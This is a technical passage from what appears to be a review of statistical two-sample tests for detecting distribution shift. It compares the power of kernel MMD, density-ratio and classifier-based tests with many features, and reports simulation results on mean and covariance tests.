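If the bandwidth is large enough, the choice of kernel and bandwidth doesn't affect how well MMD detects mean shifts, but it does affect how well MMD detects covariance changes. Yan and Zhang compare kernels with bandwidth γ = p when the covariances change but the total variance does not. The signal-to-noise ratio for the Laplace kernel is 0.6 times that of the Gaussian kernel, and for the energy distance it is 0.25 times. Halving γ doubles the ratio for the Gaussian kernel. But their theory assumes that γ grows in proportion to p, so it does not justify shrinking γ indefinitely. With a much smaller bandwidth, the kernel value is close to zero for almost every pair of inputs, and MMD becomes tiny.

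### Falling power as features are added

Kernel tests can lose power as features are added, because MMD² itself can shrink until the test can no longer distinguish it from zero. The error in estimating MMD² is of order 1/√n whatever the number of features, which made it plausible that kernel tests cope well with many features. But a small estimation error does not imply high power, as *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) points out.

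They also criticize how earlier simulations chose their shifts. Suppose the first feature's mean moves by one standard deviation. When an experimenter adds features, their means can stay the same, or each can also move by one standard deviation. If they all move, each new feature adds evidence, so a test may appear to cope well with high dimensions only because the problem has become easier. Reddi and colleagues propose holding the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the populations fixed, which in this example means moving only the first feature's mean.

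Under that rule, the power of MMD fell as features were added, at every bandwidth tested. For Gaussian data with a Gaussian kernel, the median heuristic gave the highest power, though MMD² still shrinks in proportion to 1/p. With a much smaller bandwidth, it shrinks exponentially. When the data and kernel were both of the Laplace type, however, the median heuristic also made MMD² shrink exponentially, and larger bandwidths worked better.

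Part of this loss comes from the problem itself rather than from kernels, since Chen and Qin's test loses power the same way. With 200 inputs per sample and a total squared mean shift of 1, both tests detect the shift almost always with 100 features, 72% of the time with 1,000 and 17% with 10,000. Ramdas and colleagues show that no test can do better asymptotically if the features are uncorrelated with equal variances and nothing is known about which features' means shifted. If only a few means shifted, a test that exploits this can do better, as the earlier comparison with per-feature tests showed.

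The full estimate compares every pair of inputs. A faster version uses each input only once, which reduces power further. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2014) derives the fast version's power against a mean shift. With 1,000 features, 200 inputs per sample and the same shift, its formula gives a power of 7%, compared with 72% for the full estimate.

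### Growth rates are not sample sizes

Yan and Zhang's results describe what happens as N and p grow together under stated assumptions, so they do not imply that MMD needs 1,000^1.5 ≈ 32,000 inputs to detect a change in the third or fourth moments of 1,000 features. The constants depend on the kernel and the change, and can be large.

For coin flips and Gaussians, the expansion with a Gaussian kernel and γ = 2p gives MMD² ≈ 0.023/p². With 1,000 features, MMD then needs about 2.4 million inputs per sample to detect the difference half the time, so N is about 150 times p^1.5. The constant is much smaller in one of Yan and Zhang's simulations. Its 800 features are independent in one sample, but in the other sample neighbouring features have a correlation of 0.7, and the correlation decays with distance. By their formula, MMD needs about 170 inputs per sample to detect this change half the time,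 so N is about 12 times √p. With 28 inputs per sample, Li and Chen's test would detect the change almost every time, while MMD would detect it about 9% of the time.

Gao and Shao study the opposite case, in which p grows slowly relative to N. They prove that the power approaches 1 against differences in means, variances, covariances and some higher moments. For one kind of difference in third moments, their proof requires N to grow faster than p³, whereas Yan and Zhang find some power once N grows like p^1.5. The two results are compatible because Gao and Shao's condition is sufficient for near-certain detection, and they note that it may be stricter than necessary.

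Yan and Zhang also make assumptions similar to Chen and Qin's, which exclude data in which a few directions dominate the variance. If every pair of 1,000 Gaussian features has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 71% of its average, compared with 4.5% if the features are uncorrelated. The kernel is then far from a straight line over the range of distances, and the growth rates no longer apply. Real data with a few dominant directions can behave as if they had far fewer features, which may make a kernel test more sensitive to higher moments than the growth rates in the table imply.

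### Combining several kernels

One response to these limits is to use several kernels at once. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2023), in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, compute MMD² for each of r kernels and collect the results in a vector v. Their statistic is

vᵀS⁻¹v

where S estimates the covariance matrix of v when nothing has changed. This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, so it takes account of the correlation between the r results. A multiplier bootstrap supplies the cut-off.

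Their standard version uses five Gaussian kernels, with bandwidths from half to twice the median distance. In simulations with 100 inputs per sample and 5 to 150 features, it had more power than a single kernel with the median bandwidth. In further comparisons, it also beat a single kernel whose bandwidth they had tuned using twice as much data.

The Taylor expansion suggests why combining the five results helps. With many features, the linear term dominates every result, so their noise is almost perfectly correlated. The Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight to combinations in which this shared noise cancels, which makes the smaller terms that depend on the covariances easier to detect. However, the live sample in these simulations always had larger variances than the training sample, so the gain was on changes that a comparison of covariances would also detect. The simulations provide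 little evidence about shifts that leave the means and covariances unchanged.

Chatterjee and Bhattacharya also analyse diluted shifts, in which a fraction δ of the live inputs comes from a different distribution. For a fixed number of features, their test keeps some power even if δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If the fraction of affected inputs halves, keeping the same power therefore takes roughly four times as much data.

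### Changing the distance or learning the kernel

A different kernel can make a difficult shift easy to detect. Gao and Shao's simulations include a distance, which Zhu and Shao recommended in 2021, that adds up the absolute differences over all features instead of taking the square root of the summed squares. With this distance, the energy distance is the sum of the features' separate energy distances. In the coin-flip example with 1,000 features, it is 1,000 × 0.205 = 205, and with 200 inputs per sample its estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.28 when nothing has changed. A handful of inputs would be enough to detect the shift. But this energy distance is zero whenever each feature's own distribution stays the same, so it misses the shift among the bank's applicants whose debts mirror their incomes.

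An analyst seldom knows in advance which distance suits the shift, but can learn the kernel from data. A neural network turns each input into a list of features, which the kernel compares. The analyst trains the network on part of each sample to maximize MMD² divided by its estimated standard deviation, which approximately maximizes the test's power, and then runs the test on the rest. A useful feature for telling coin-flip inputs from Gaussian ones would be the sum of the fourth powers of an input's values, which is exactly 1,000 for every coin-flip input and averages 3,000 for Gaussian inputs, with a standard deviation of about 310.

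Most of this theory assumes that the two samples have comparable sizes, but in monitoring they rarely do. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) extends the theory to the case where one sample is far larger, and finds that the smaller sample determines the precision. The paper uses this result to learn kernels from all the available data, and reports that this better distinguishes the CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-10.1, a later set built to resemble them.

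Learning a kernel uses data that the test could otherwise have used, and it can fail if the training data contain too few examples of the change. In the diluted example with 200 live inputs, each half contains about one input that has moved, which is far too few to learn from. *Low-Rank Thinning* (2025) gives the first guarantees of power at finite sample sizes for tests with learned neural-network kernels. The guarantees apply only when the MMD under the learned kernel exceeds a certain level, so they do not ensure that training will find a kernel that separates the populations. The paper analyses a method that first compresses each sample to a small representative subset to avoid comparing every pair of inputs.

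### Using fewer features

Using fewer features weakens the averaging that makes kernels behave linearly. If the analyst keeps ten of the 1,000 features in the coin-flip example, MMD needs roughly 1,600 inputs per sample to detect the shift half the time, instead of 2.4 million. With a single feature, a few dozen inputs per sample are enough.

However, the reduction has to preserve the change. A feature that averages all 1,000 values would hide it, because the average of 1,000 coin flips is almost exactly Gaussian. Principal components don't help either, since both populations have the same variance in every direction.

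*Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) reduces the kernel test to a few of the directions that make up the MMD. In a simulation where only the location changed, the test with one direction and the median bandwidth had a power near 5%. The paper reports a power of 96.6% after raising the bandwidth so far that the kernel effectively compared squared Euclidean distances, which turns the test back into a comparison of means.

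## What theory shows about density-ratio and classifier tests

The density ratio r(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which appeared earlier as a set of weights, fully describes how the live population differs from the training population. It is 1 for every input if the populations are identical. An estimate of the ratio can therefore be used both to test for a shift and to correct a model for it. One way to estimate the ratio is to train a classifier to tell live inputs from training inputs.

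### Estimating the density ratio

Estimating the two densities separately and dividing them tends to work badly with many features, because a small error in P(x) becomes a large error in the ratio wherever P(x) is small. Most methods estimate the ratio directly:

- Kernel mean matching gives each training input a weight, chosen to make the MMD between the weighted training sample and the live sample as small as possible. The weights have to lie between 0 and a fixed maximum and average about 1. With the kernel (1 + xᵀy)², the method matches the means and covariances of the two samples as closely as it can.
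- KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, writes the estimate r̂ as a sum of kernel functions with non-negative coefficients. It makes the average of log r̂ over the live inputs as large as possible while keeping the average of r̂ over the training inputs at 1. The maximum is an estimate of the divergence K.
- Least-squares fitting minimizes the average of (r̂ − r)² over the training population.
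- Classification estimates the probability c(x) that an input x from the pooled data is live, and converts it into a ratio.

Least-squares fitting looks impossible at first, since r is unknown. But averaging r̂(x)r(x) over the training population is the same as averaging r̂(x) over the live one. Apart from a constant, the squared error is therefore

(average of r̂² over training inputs) − 2 (average of r̂ over live inputs)

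If r̂ is a weighted sum of fixed functions, minimizing this only requires solving linear equations. *Machine Failure Detection Based on Projected Quantum Models* (2026) uses the method for this reason.

The conversion formula for classifiers, which Holzmann and Meister (2026), in *Local polynomial density ratio estimation*, include in a survey of these methods, is

r̂(x) = (n₁/n₂) · c(x)/(1 − c(x))

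The factor n₁/n₂ corrects for unequal sample sizes. With 10,000 training and 200 live inputs, an input to which the classifier assigns a 5% probability of being live has a ratio of 50 × 0.05/0.95 ≈ 2.6, so it is more typical of the live population even though the classifier would label it as training data.

Without further assumptions, all these methods need enormous samples when there are many features. Holzmann and Meister prove that the best achievable squared error at a given point falls in proportion to n^(−2s/(2s + p)), where n is the smaller sample size, p is the number of features and s measures how smooth the ratio is. For s = 2, halving this error takes 2.4 times as much data with one feature, 11 times as much with ten features and about 10⁷⁵ times as much with 1,000. Neural networks can need fewer samples when the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, according to recent theory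 described in *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026). Assuming a simple form for the ratio can also help.

### How the ratio depends on means and covariances

If both populations are Gaussian, the log ratio is

log r(x) = ½ [(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ₁⁻¹(x − μ₁) − (x − μ₂)ᵀΣ₂⁻¹(x − μ₂) + log(|Σ₁|/|Σ₂|)]

This compares the squared Mahalanobis distances from x to the two means. It is quadratic in x and depends only on the means and covariances. In the earlier two-feature example, where the correlation rises from 0 to 0.6, it works out as

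log r(x) = 0.22 − 0.28(x₁² + x₂²) + 0.94x₁x₂

An input one standard deviation above average on both features is 1.8 times as likely in the live population as in the training population. For an input one standard deviation above average on one feature and one below on the other, the ratio is 0.28.

If the covariances are equal, the quadratic terms cancel. With δ = μ₂ − μ₁, this leaves

log r(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2)

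Ronald Fisher's linear discriminant analysis (LDA) replaces the means and covariance in this formula with estimates and labels an input as live if the score is positive. The average LDA score over the live sample minus the average over the training sample is (x̄₂ − x̄₁)ᵀS⁻¹(x̄₂ − x̄₁), which is Hotelling's T² without the factor h. Hotelling's test therefore measures how well LDA separates the two samples it was fitted to.

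Logistic regression also assumes that the log ratio is linear in its input variables. If the means of those variables are the same in both populations, its coefficients approach zero as the samples grow. In the two-feature example, it cannot distinguish the populations using x₁ and x₂ alone, but it can recover the ratio if the analyst adds their squares and product. With 1,000 features there are 500,500 squares and products, so fitting a quadratic classifier involves the same estimation problem as comparing covariance matrices.

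### From a ratio to a test statistic

A common test statistic is an estimate of the Pearson divergence, which is half the average of (r − 1)² over the training population. *Density Ratio Estimation via Sampling along Generalized Geodesics on Statistical Manifolds* (2024) estimates it by

½ (average of r̂ over live inputs) − (average of r̂ over training inputs) + ½

This is zero if r̂ is 1 everywhere. A permutation test supplies the p-value, with a new estimate of the ratio for every shuffle.

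Least-squares density-ratio fitting becomes a moment test when it uses simple functions. With only a constant and the raw features, the fitted ratio is 1 + (x̄₂ − x̄₁)ᵀS₁⁻¹(x − x̄₁), if S₁ is computed with divisor n₁. The estimated divergence is then half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the sample means. Adding squares and products of the features brings in the covariances. If the training population is standard Gaussian and the live population has the same means, these terms add a quarter of the squared Frobenius distance between the covariance matrices to the divergence. In the two-feature example this is 0.72/4 = 0.18, compared with a true Pearson divergence of 0.28. A density-ratio test can detect differences beyond means and covariances only if it uses functions beyond squares and products, such as kernel functions.

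The Pearson divergence is not symmetric, so the test result depends on which population goes in the numerator of the density ratio. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) describes trying both directions and keeping the smaller p-value, which raised power in experiments with only a moderate increase in false alarms. In the worst case this rule doubles the false alarm rate, which can be prevented by doubling the smaller p-value.

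### Weights and the effective sample size

An estimated ratio also provides weights for correcting a model, which a test of means or covariances alone does not. The bank could use these weights to refit its credit model, or to estimate the model's error among new applicants before any of them has had time to default. Both uses assume covariate shift. Hou and Xia (2026) explain in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* that an unbiased estimate of the error generally requires weights, but refitting may not, because a correctly specified model can learn the right relation from unweighted data.

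Weighting has a price, since a few training inputs may count for most of the total. The effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ²,

is roughly the number of equally weighted inputs that would give an average of the same precision. With the true ratio as weights, it is about n₁ divided by the average of r² over the training population, or n₁/(1 + 2 × Pearson divergence). The statistic that detects the shift thus also determines how costly the correction is.

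For Gaussians with the same covariance, weighting by the density ratio reduces the effective sample size to a fraction e^(−D²) of the original. In the bank example, this fraction is 73% if debts rise with incomes (D² = 0.31) and 29% if debts fall while incomes rise (D² = 1.25). In the example with 1,000 features, 200 inputs per sample and a total squared mean shift of 1, it is 37%, so the 200 training inputs are equivalent to about 74.

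Changes in variance can reduce the effective fraction of the sample much more. If the means are equal, each direction in which the variance changes by a factor v multiplies the fraction by √(1 − (v − 1)²). A 1% rise in each of the 1,000 variances leaves 95% of the sample, but a 20% rise leaves about a billionth. If the variance at least doubles in any direction, the average of r² is infinite, and a few inputs continue to dominate the weighted average however large the training sample is. This happens when the bank's correlation changes from 0.6 to −0.6, because the variance in one direction quadruples.

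The usual remedy is to cap the weights, which Hou and Xia show can make weighted regression much more stable. In the 1,000-feature example, capping the true weights at 5 raises the effective share from 37% to 48% and removes about 5% of the total weight. This introduces some bias, since the capped inputs are the ones most typical of the live population. Another remedy is to estimate the relative ratio

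Q(x)/(βQ(x) + (1 − β)P(x)),

which never exceeds 1/β. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) estimates this ratio, truncates it and converts it back to an ordinary one. The paper's guarantees require the unlabelled sample to grow as a power of the labelled one.

These calculations use the true ratio, and an estimated ratio may do much worse. In the 1,000-feature example, the squared distance between the sample means averages 11, of which 10 is noise. If the analyst puts the sample means into the Gaussian formula, the log weights have a standard deviation of about 3.3 instead of 1, and a few training inputs get most of the weight. The analyst has to shrink the estimate or use fewer features, even though tests can detect the shift.

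General guarantees exist but are weak. Adil and Błasiok consider estimating the live average of a bounded quantity, such as a model's error. They prove that when both populations belong to the same exponential family, as two Gaussians do, weights from logistic regression can estimate this average to within ε using a number of inputs proportional to 1/ε⁸. Halving ε could therefore take 256 times as much data. They also point out that the standard guarantee for kernel mean matching is no better than one for the simpler method of learning the quantity from the training data, predicting it for each live input and averaging the predictions.

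Weights also allow other tests for the live population. In *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*, Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021) draw a smaller sample from the original one with probabilities based on the ratio, then apply an existing test to it. The bank could use this to check whether its model would be equally accurate for two groups of new applicants. The theory requires the average of r² to be finite and the new sample to grow more slowly than √n₁. For 10,000 training inputs, that suggests a sample of fewer than about 100.

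### The classifier two-sample test

The classifier two-sample test skips the ratio and uses only the classifier's accuracy. With samples of equal size, it works as follows:

1. Label every training input 0 and every live input 1, and split each sample in half.
2. Train a classifier on the first halves to predict the label.
3. Apply it to the second halves and count the correct predictions.
4. Raise an alarm if the count is higher than chance would explain.

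Step 3 needs held-out inputs because a flexible classifier can memorize the labels of the inputs it was trained on. If the populations are identical, each held-out prediction has on average a ½ probability of being right, whichever classifier is used, so the cut-off comes from the binomial distribution. With 200 held-out inputs, 112 correct predictions give a p-value just above 0.05, so rejecting at the 5% level requires at least 113. This cut-off is conservative if the classifier favours one label. If the samples differ in size, the analyst averages the accuracy on training inputs and the accuracy on live inputs, so that always guessing the larger group still scores 50%.

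The alternative is a permutation test. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) describe two versions in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*. The faster one keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the held-out labels. The other shuffles all the labels and retrains the classifier each time, which may give a less conservative cut-off. Kim and colleagues also prove that if the classifier's accuracy stays above 50% by some fixed margin as the samples grow, the power of either version approaches 1, for any type of classifier and any number of features.

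*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) relates classifier accuracy to the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two populations' probabilities for any set of inputs. The best possible accuracy is ½ plus half this distance. A trained classifier usually does worse, so its true accuracy gives only a lower bound on the distance.

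The 1,000-feature example shows how far below the best a trained classifier can be. The best possible classifier is right Φ(D/2) = Φ(0.5) = 69% of the time, which corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.38. But an analyst with 200 inputs per sample has only 100 of each for training. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, give the expected accuracy of LDA with a known covariance matrix and m training inputs per group as

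Φ((D/2)/√(1 + 2p/(mD²)))

The classifier's expected accuracy here is Φ(0.5/√21) = 54%. On 200 held-out inputs, the standard error of the accuracy is 3.5 percentage points, so the expected accuracy is only 1.2 standard errors above chance. The classifier test detects the shift about a third of the time, compared with 72% for Chen and Qin's test.

### Why counting correct predictions costs power

Two steps weaken the classifier test. First, the analyst learns the direction of the shift from one half of the data and measures the shift on the other half, which divides the signal-to-noise ratio by √2. Second, the analyst reduces each score to right or wrong, which multiplies the ratio by √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Together, these steps leave 1/√π ≈ 0.56 of the original ratio.

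Kim and colleagues prove that this factor is exact in the limit as p and n grow in proportion, for Gaussian populations with a common covariance, equal sample sizes, an even split and a small shift. The factor applies to LDA with a known covariance compared with the corresponding Hotelling test. It also applies to versions of LDA that leave out the covariance or use only the variances, compared with the tests of Bai and Saranadasa and of Srivastava and Du, respectively. The accuracy test needs √π ≈ 1.77 times as many inputs to match the direct test, or about 350 per sample in the example.

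*Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) states that LDA accuracy needs at least 6.3 times as many inputs as Hotelling's test. The published factor of 1.77 is a better guide, because the 6.3 figure relies on the 2016 version of the theory, which used twice the correct variance for the held-out accuracy. *Better-Than-Chance Classification* is right, however, that a test based on accuracy often cannot use its full 5% allowance for false alarms, because accuracy can take only a limited number of values. In the example, the binomial cut-off of 113 has a false alarm rate of only 3.8%.

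The next table compares several ways of using the same 400 inputs. All assume a known covariance matrix. The last four estimate the direction of the shift from half the data.

| Test | Power |
|---|---|
| Chen and Qin's test on all inputs | 0.72 |
| Difference between average scores on held-out inputs | 0.46 |
| Ranks of the held-out scores | 0.44 |
| Correct predictions, normal cut-off | 0.34 |
| Correct predictions, binomial cut-off | 0.29 |

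The theory also shows that detecting a shift takes less data than classifying individual inputs well. For a fixed D, the power approaches 1 if n grows faster than √p, while accurate classification needs n to grow faster than p. In the example, LDA would be 61% accurate with 1,000 training inputs per group and 68% accurate with 10,000. A classifier that performs poorly on single inputs can therefore provide evidence of a shift in a whole sample.

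Accuracy tests do relatively better when the data have heavy tails, because an extreme input can add at most one error. For a multivariate t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the factor rises from 0.56 to 0.69.

### Using scores and ranks instead

Thresholding a classifier's probabilities discards information, so several tests use the probabilities directly, including one in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019). *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) studies a test whose statistic is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of being live and the overall share of live inputs. If LDA supplies the probabilities and the number of features is fixed, this test has asymptotically the same power as Hotelling's, so it avoids the loss from thresholding. The test doesn't require splitting the data, because it computes the statistic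 on the inputs used for fitting and sets its cut-off by permutation.

A rank-based test needs only a score that orders the inputs sensibly. In *Conformal C2ST*, Bansal, Chen and Scott (2025) rank each held-out live input's score among those of held-out training inputs, as Hu and Lei do, but without reweighting. One version of their test draws a fresh batch of training inputs for each live input and has an exact false alarm rate. The other reuses the same training inputs and is valid only in large samples. The fresh-batch version suits monitoring, where the training sample is often much larger than the live one, as long as the batches exclude inputs used to fit the classifier.

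Bansal and colleagues illustrate why ranks are more robust with an example in which two Gaussian populations have means that differ by half a standard deviation in one of two features. Moving the classifier's boundary far from the best position makes it label almost every input the same way, so the accuracy test loses its power. The ranks stay the same because the order of the scores does not change. Rotating the boundary changes the order, and after a quarter turn the rank test also has only 5% power. More generally, if the estimated density ratio has a root-mean-square error of ε, the average rank moves towards the value it would have without a shift by at most a constant multiple of ε^(2/3).

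They also compared true and approximate distributions of 256-pixel galaxy images in a gravitational lensing problem. When the approximation had an intermediate level of error, the accuracy test had a power of 76%, the rank test with shared training inputs had 92%, and the rank test with fresh batches of 50 inputs had 98%. A test that combines several kernels had a power of 18%.

A poor classifier reduces the power of these tests but does not cause false alarms. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) proves this for large samples, both for a single split and, under an additional assumption, for cross-fitting, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the held-out part. Its test also includes a tolerance, so it raises an alarm only if the two samples are more distinguishable than a chosen level. In Hu and Lei's test of the covariate-shift assumption,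 by contrast, errors in the density ratio can cause false alarms.

### When a flexible classifier does better

A flexible classifier has its clearest advantage when the shift leaves the means and covariances unchanged. In the coin-flip example, a decision tree can recognize live inputs by checking whether a single feature is very close to 1 or −1. For the bank's applicants whose standardized debt equals their standardized income or its negative, a classifier only has to learn that the two absolute values match. Both classifiers would need little data.

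Most changes are harder to learn, so the choice of test depends partly on how much data is available. Kim and colleagues recommend a specialized test when data are scarce and the analyst can say what kind of change to expect. They recommend a flexible classifier when data are abundant or highly structured, as images are, and the possible differences are hard to specify.

Features learned from other data can make up for a small sample. Suppose a pretrained network condenses the 1,000 features into ten that keep the entire mean shift. With 100 training inputs per group, LDA then reaches an accuracy of 68% instead of 54%, and the accuracy test detects the shift almost every time. Chen and Qin's test does too when applied to the same ten features, so a classifier has an advantage only if the change in those features goes beyond means and covariances.

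Accuracy tests also have theoretical support beyond Gaussian shifts. Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy prove in *Minimax optimal testing via classification* (2023) that, for several broad classes of distributions, including smooth densities, some accuracy test needs at most a constant factor more data than the best possible test. The constant may be large, and the result concerns specially constructed classifiers.

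Gerber and colleagues also find that the most accurate classifier is not always the best one for testing. In the earlier example, 1% of live inputs move five standard deviations. A rule that flags inputs more than four standard deviations above the training mean is right only 50.4% of the time, so comparing its accuracy with 50% would not detect the shift. But the rule almost never flags a training input. If it flags one of 200 live inputs and none of 10,000 held-out training inputs, a permutation test gives a p-value of 200/10,200 ≈ 0.02. Comparing how often the classifier flags inputs in each sample is therefore better than using its overall accuracy.

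*Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (English, Lai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the classifier with the kind of network that image generators use. The method adds random noise to the inputs and trains networks to remove it, learning one denoising rule for each population. The paper proves that the populations are identical exactly when the best possible rules agree at any single noise level. The test therefore checks on held-out data whether each population's rule denoises that population's inputs better than the other rule does. With suitable weights, these differences in performance add up over noise levels to the Jeffreys divergence between the noisy populations, which is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions. Without the noise, the Jeffreys divergence would be 1 in the 1,000-feature example and 0.56 in the two-feature one.

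The cut-off comes from a permutation test. On one synthetic and three image benchmarks, the test's power was up to 33 percentage points higher than that of the strongest competing test with the same total amount of data. The statistic is a difference between averages of scores for individual inputs, so one can also see which inputs contributed most to an alarm. Which network output and weights worked best depended on the type of data, so a monitoring team would have to choose both before looking at the live sample.

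## Simulations in which the true shift is known

Most of the power figures so far come from formulas that are exact only in the limit. Simulations check these figures at realistic sample sizes. The researcher draws both samples from known distributions, runs the test and repeats this many times. The share of repetitions in which the test raises an alarm estimates its power, or its size if the two distributions are the same.

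### Tests of means, covariances and both

Yu and colleagues drew 100 or 200 inputs per sample, with 100 to 1,000 features, and repeated each experiment 5,000 times. They ran Chen and Qin's mean test, Li and Chen's covariance test, the versions of both that are more sensitive to sparse changes, and the joint test that combines the two p-values. The training features were independent with variance 1. The dense mean shift moved 15% of the means, each by about 0.1 standard deviations when there were 1,000 features. The dense covariance shift raised every variance by 4% and gave neighbouring features a correlation of 0.19. This shift is only loosely "dense", since it changes about 3,000 of the million covariance entries. The table shows the percentage of repetitions in which each test raised an alarm with 1,000 features.

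| Shift | Inputs per sample | Mean test | Covariance test | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means only | 100 | 47 | 4 | 37 |
| Means only | 200 | 91 | 5 | 85 |
| Covariances only | 100 | 5 | 60 | 47 |
| Covariances only | 200 | 5 | 98 | 96 |
| Both | 100 | 46 | 60 | 76 |
| Both | 200 | 89 | 98 | 99.9 |

With 100 inputs, compared with the better single test, the joint test loses 10 to 13 percentage points of power when only one moment changes and gains 16 when both do. But analysts seldom know which moment will change, so the realistic alternative is to run both tests at the 2.5% level, which by calculation would detect the three shifts about 38%, 48% and 66% of the time. Compared with this, the joint test loses almost no power. Two other ways of combining the tests did worse when both moments changed. Adding the squared statistics detected the shift 59% of the time, and a combination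 based on the Cauchy distribution detected it 57% of the time. Squaring reduces power because an unusually low statistic then counts as much as an unusually high one.

The formulas from the earlier sections predict these results well. For 100 inputs, they give 48% for the mean test against a mean shift and 60% for the covariance test against a covariance shift. They can therefore give a rough estimate of how the two tests would have performed in other simulations with independent Gaussian features where the tests were not run.

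The original tests are weak against sparse shifts. When one of 1,000 means moved by 0.79 standard deviations, Chen and Qin's test detected the shift 40% of the time with 200 inputs, and the enhanced version detected it 99.7% of the time. With 100 inputs, the detection rates were 18% and 79%. Ordinary per-feature tests with a Bonferroni correction would detect it about 93% of the time at that sample size, because their threshold is lower than the enhanced test's. For a sparse covariance shift, Li and Chen's test had a power of 10% with 200 inputs and the enhanced version 99%, but the enhanced version's power was only 38% with 100 inputs. This shift was also extreme, since it raised the correlation within four pairs of features from zero to about 0.96.

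### False alarms with correlated and non-Gaussian features

Yu and colleagues also measured the false alarm rates of their tests on features from a moderately skewed Gamma distribution, and all the rates were between 4.4% and 5.9%. However, the features were independent, which is the easiest case for these tests.

Shu and Zhu also made the features correlated. They gave every pair the same correlation and built the features from Gaussian, heavier-tailed Laplace, or strongly skewed chi-squared variables. The next table gives false alarm rates (%) at the nominal 5% level for Li and Chen's test and for a maximum-type test with the bootstrap cut-off of Chang and colleagues. Each range covers 100 and 200 features and three pairs of sample sizes, from 60 and 60 to 120 and 150.

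| Distribution | Li and Chen, correlation 0.1 | Li and Chen, correlation 0.9 | Maximum-type, correlation 0.1 | Maximum-type, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 7.3–9.7 | 8.5–11.7 | 5.3–8.3 | 4.3–6.3 |
| Laplace | 8.0–8.9 | 16.7–21.3 | 1.5–2.7 | 4.0–6.6 |
| Chi-squared | 8.9–10.1 | 23.9–26.9 | 0.5–1.4 | 3.4–5.2 |

Even with Gaussian data, Li and Chen's test raises too many false alarms in this design, because one direction dominates the variance and makes the normal cut-off inaccurate. Skewness makes the problem much worse. At a correlation of 0.9, a single random variable accounts for 81% of the variance of almost every feature, so its skewness does not average out. The larger samples did not consistently help. When correlations instead faded with the distance between features, no direction dominated as much, and the test's false alarm rate never exceeded 12.8%.

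With weakly correlated chi-squared features, the maximum-type test almost never raises a false alarm, which also makes real changes harder to detect. The false alarm rate of Shu and Zhu's test stayed between 4.0% and 6.8% under equal correlations, and between 4.4% and 7.5% under fading ones.

Heavy tails affect mean tests too. *Cauchy-Combined Hettmansperger-Randles Location Tests in High Dimensions*, a paper from October 2026, reports simulations with Gaussian, heavy-tailed and contaminated data. The false alarm rate of a ridge-regularized Hotelling test was close to the nominal level on Gaussian data but tended to be too low on the heavy-tailed and contaminated data. It was furthest below the nominal level for the t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has an infinite fourth moment. The paper's robust test kept its power in these cases and was competitive on Gaussian data.

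### Per-feature tests and general distances

Tan, Shih and colleagues (*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, 2025) compared per-feature Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests with three distances between whole distributions: MMD, a nearest-neighbour estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance inputs move under optimal transport. To save computing time, they split the data into batches of 100, computed a distance for each pair of batches, and applied a t-test to the results. The data had 100 Gaussian features, with 5,000 live inputs and 10,000 from the training population. The table gives the percentage of 100 repetitions that raised an alarm, so a figure near 50 has a standard error of 5 points.

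| Shift in all 100 features | Per-feature tests | MMD | Kullback–Leibler | Earth mover's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means rise by 0.03 | 87 | 48 | 3 | 7 |
| Variances rise by 5% | 12 | 15 | 100 | 100 |
| Correlations rise from 0 to 0.05 | 5 | 21 | 70 | 6 |

The paper gives a mean of 1 for every live feature in the last two rows. This must be a misprint, because with those means the per-feature tests would have raised an alarm every time.

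The per-feature tests did best against the mean shift but, as expected, could not detect the change in correlation. No method did well on all three shifts. Tan and colleagues did not test means or covariances directly, but according to the formulas, such tests would detect each of these shifts almost every time. They would also do better than the four methods on smaller shifts. If all means rise by 0.01, Chen and Qin's test has power of about 70%, while the best of the four methods reached 9%. If all variances rise by 0.5%, a comparison of total variances has power of 53%, compared with 31% for the earth mover's distance. Part of this gap comes from batching, which leaves most pairs of inputs uncompared.

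In another experiment, Tan and colleagues gave each method about the same amount of computation instead of the same data. The per-feature tests could then use 87,900 inputs in each window, batched MMD 10,000, and MMD with a permutation test only 100. Their power to detect a mean shift of 0.03 was 100%, 75% and 4%, respectively. These figures reflect speed as much as statistical efficiency, so the comparison is reasonable for a company with far more data than it can process but irrelevant to one with a few hundred live inputs.

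### Graph-based tests

Graph-based tests use only the distances between inputs. The original version, from 1979, links all the pooled inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest total length, and counts the edges that join a training input to a live one. An unusually low count suggests that the samples occupy different regions. The generalized edge-count test counts the edges within each sample separately, and a weighted version allows for unequal sample sizes.

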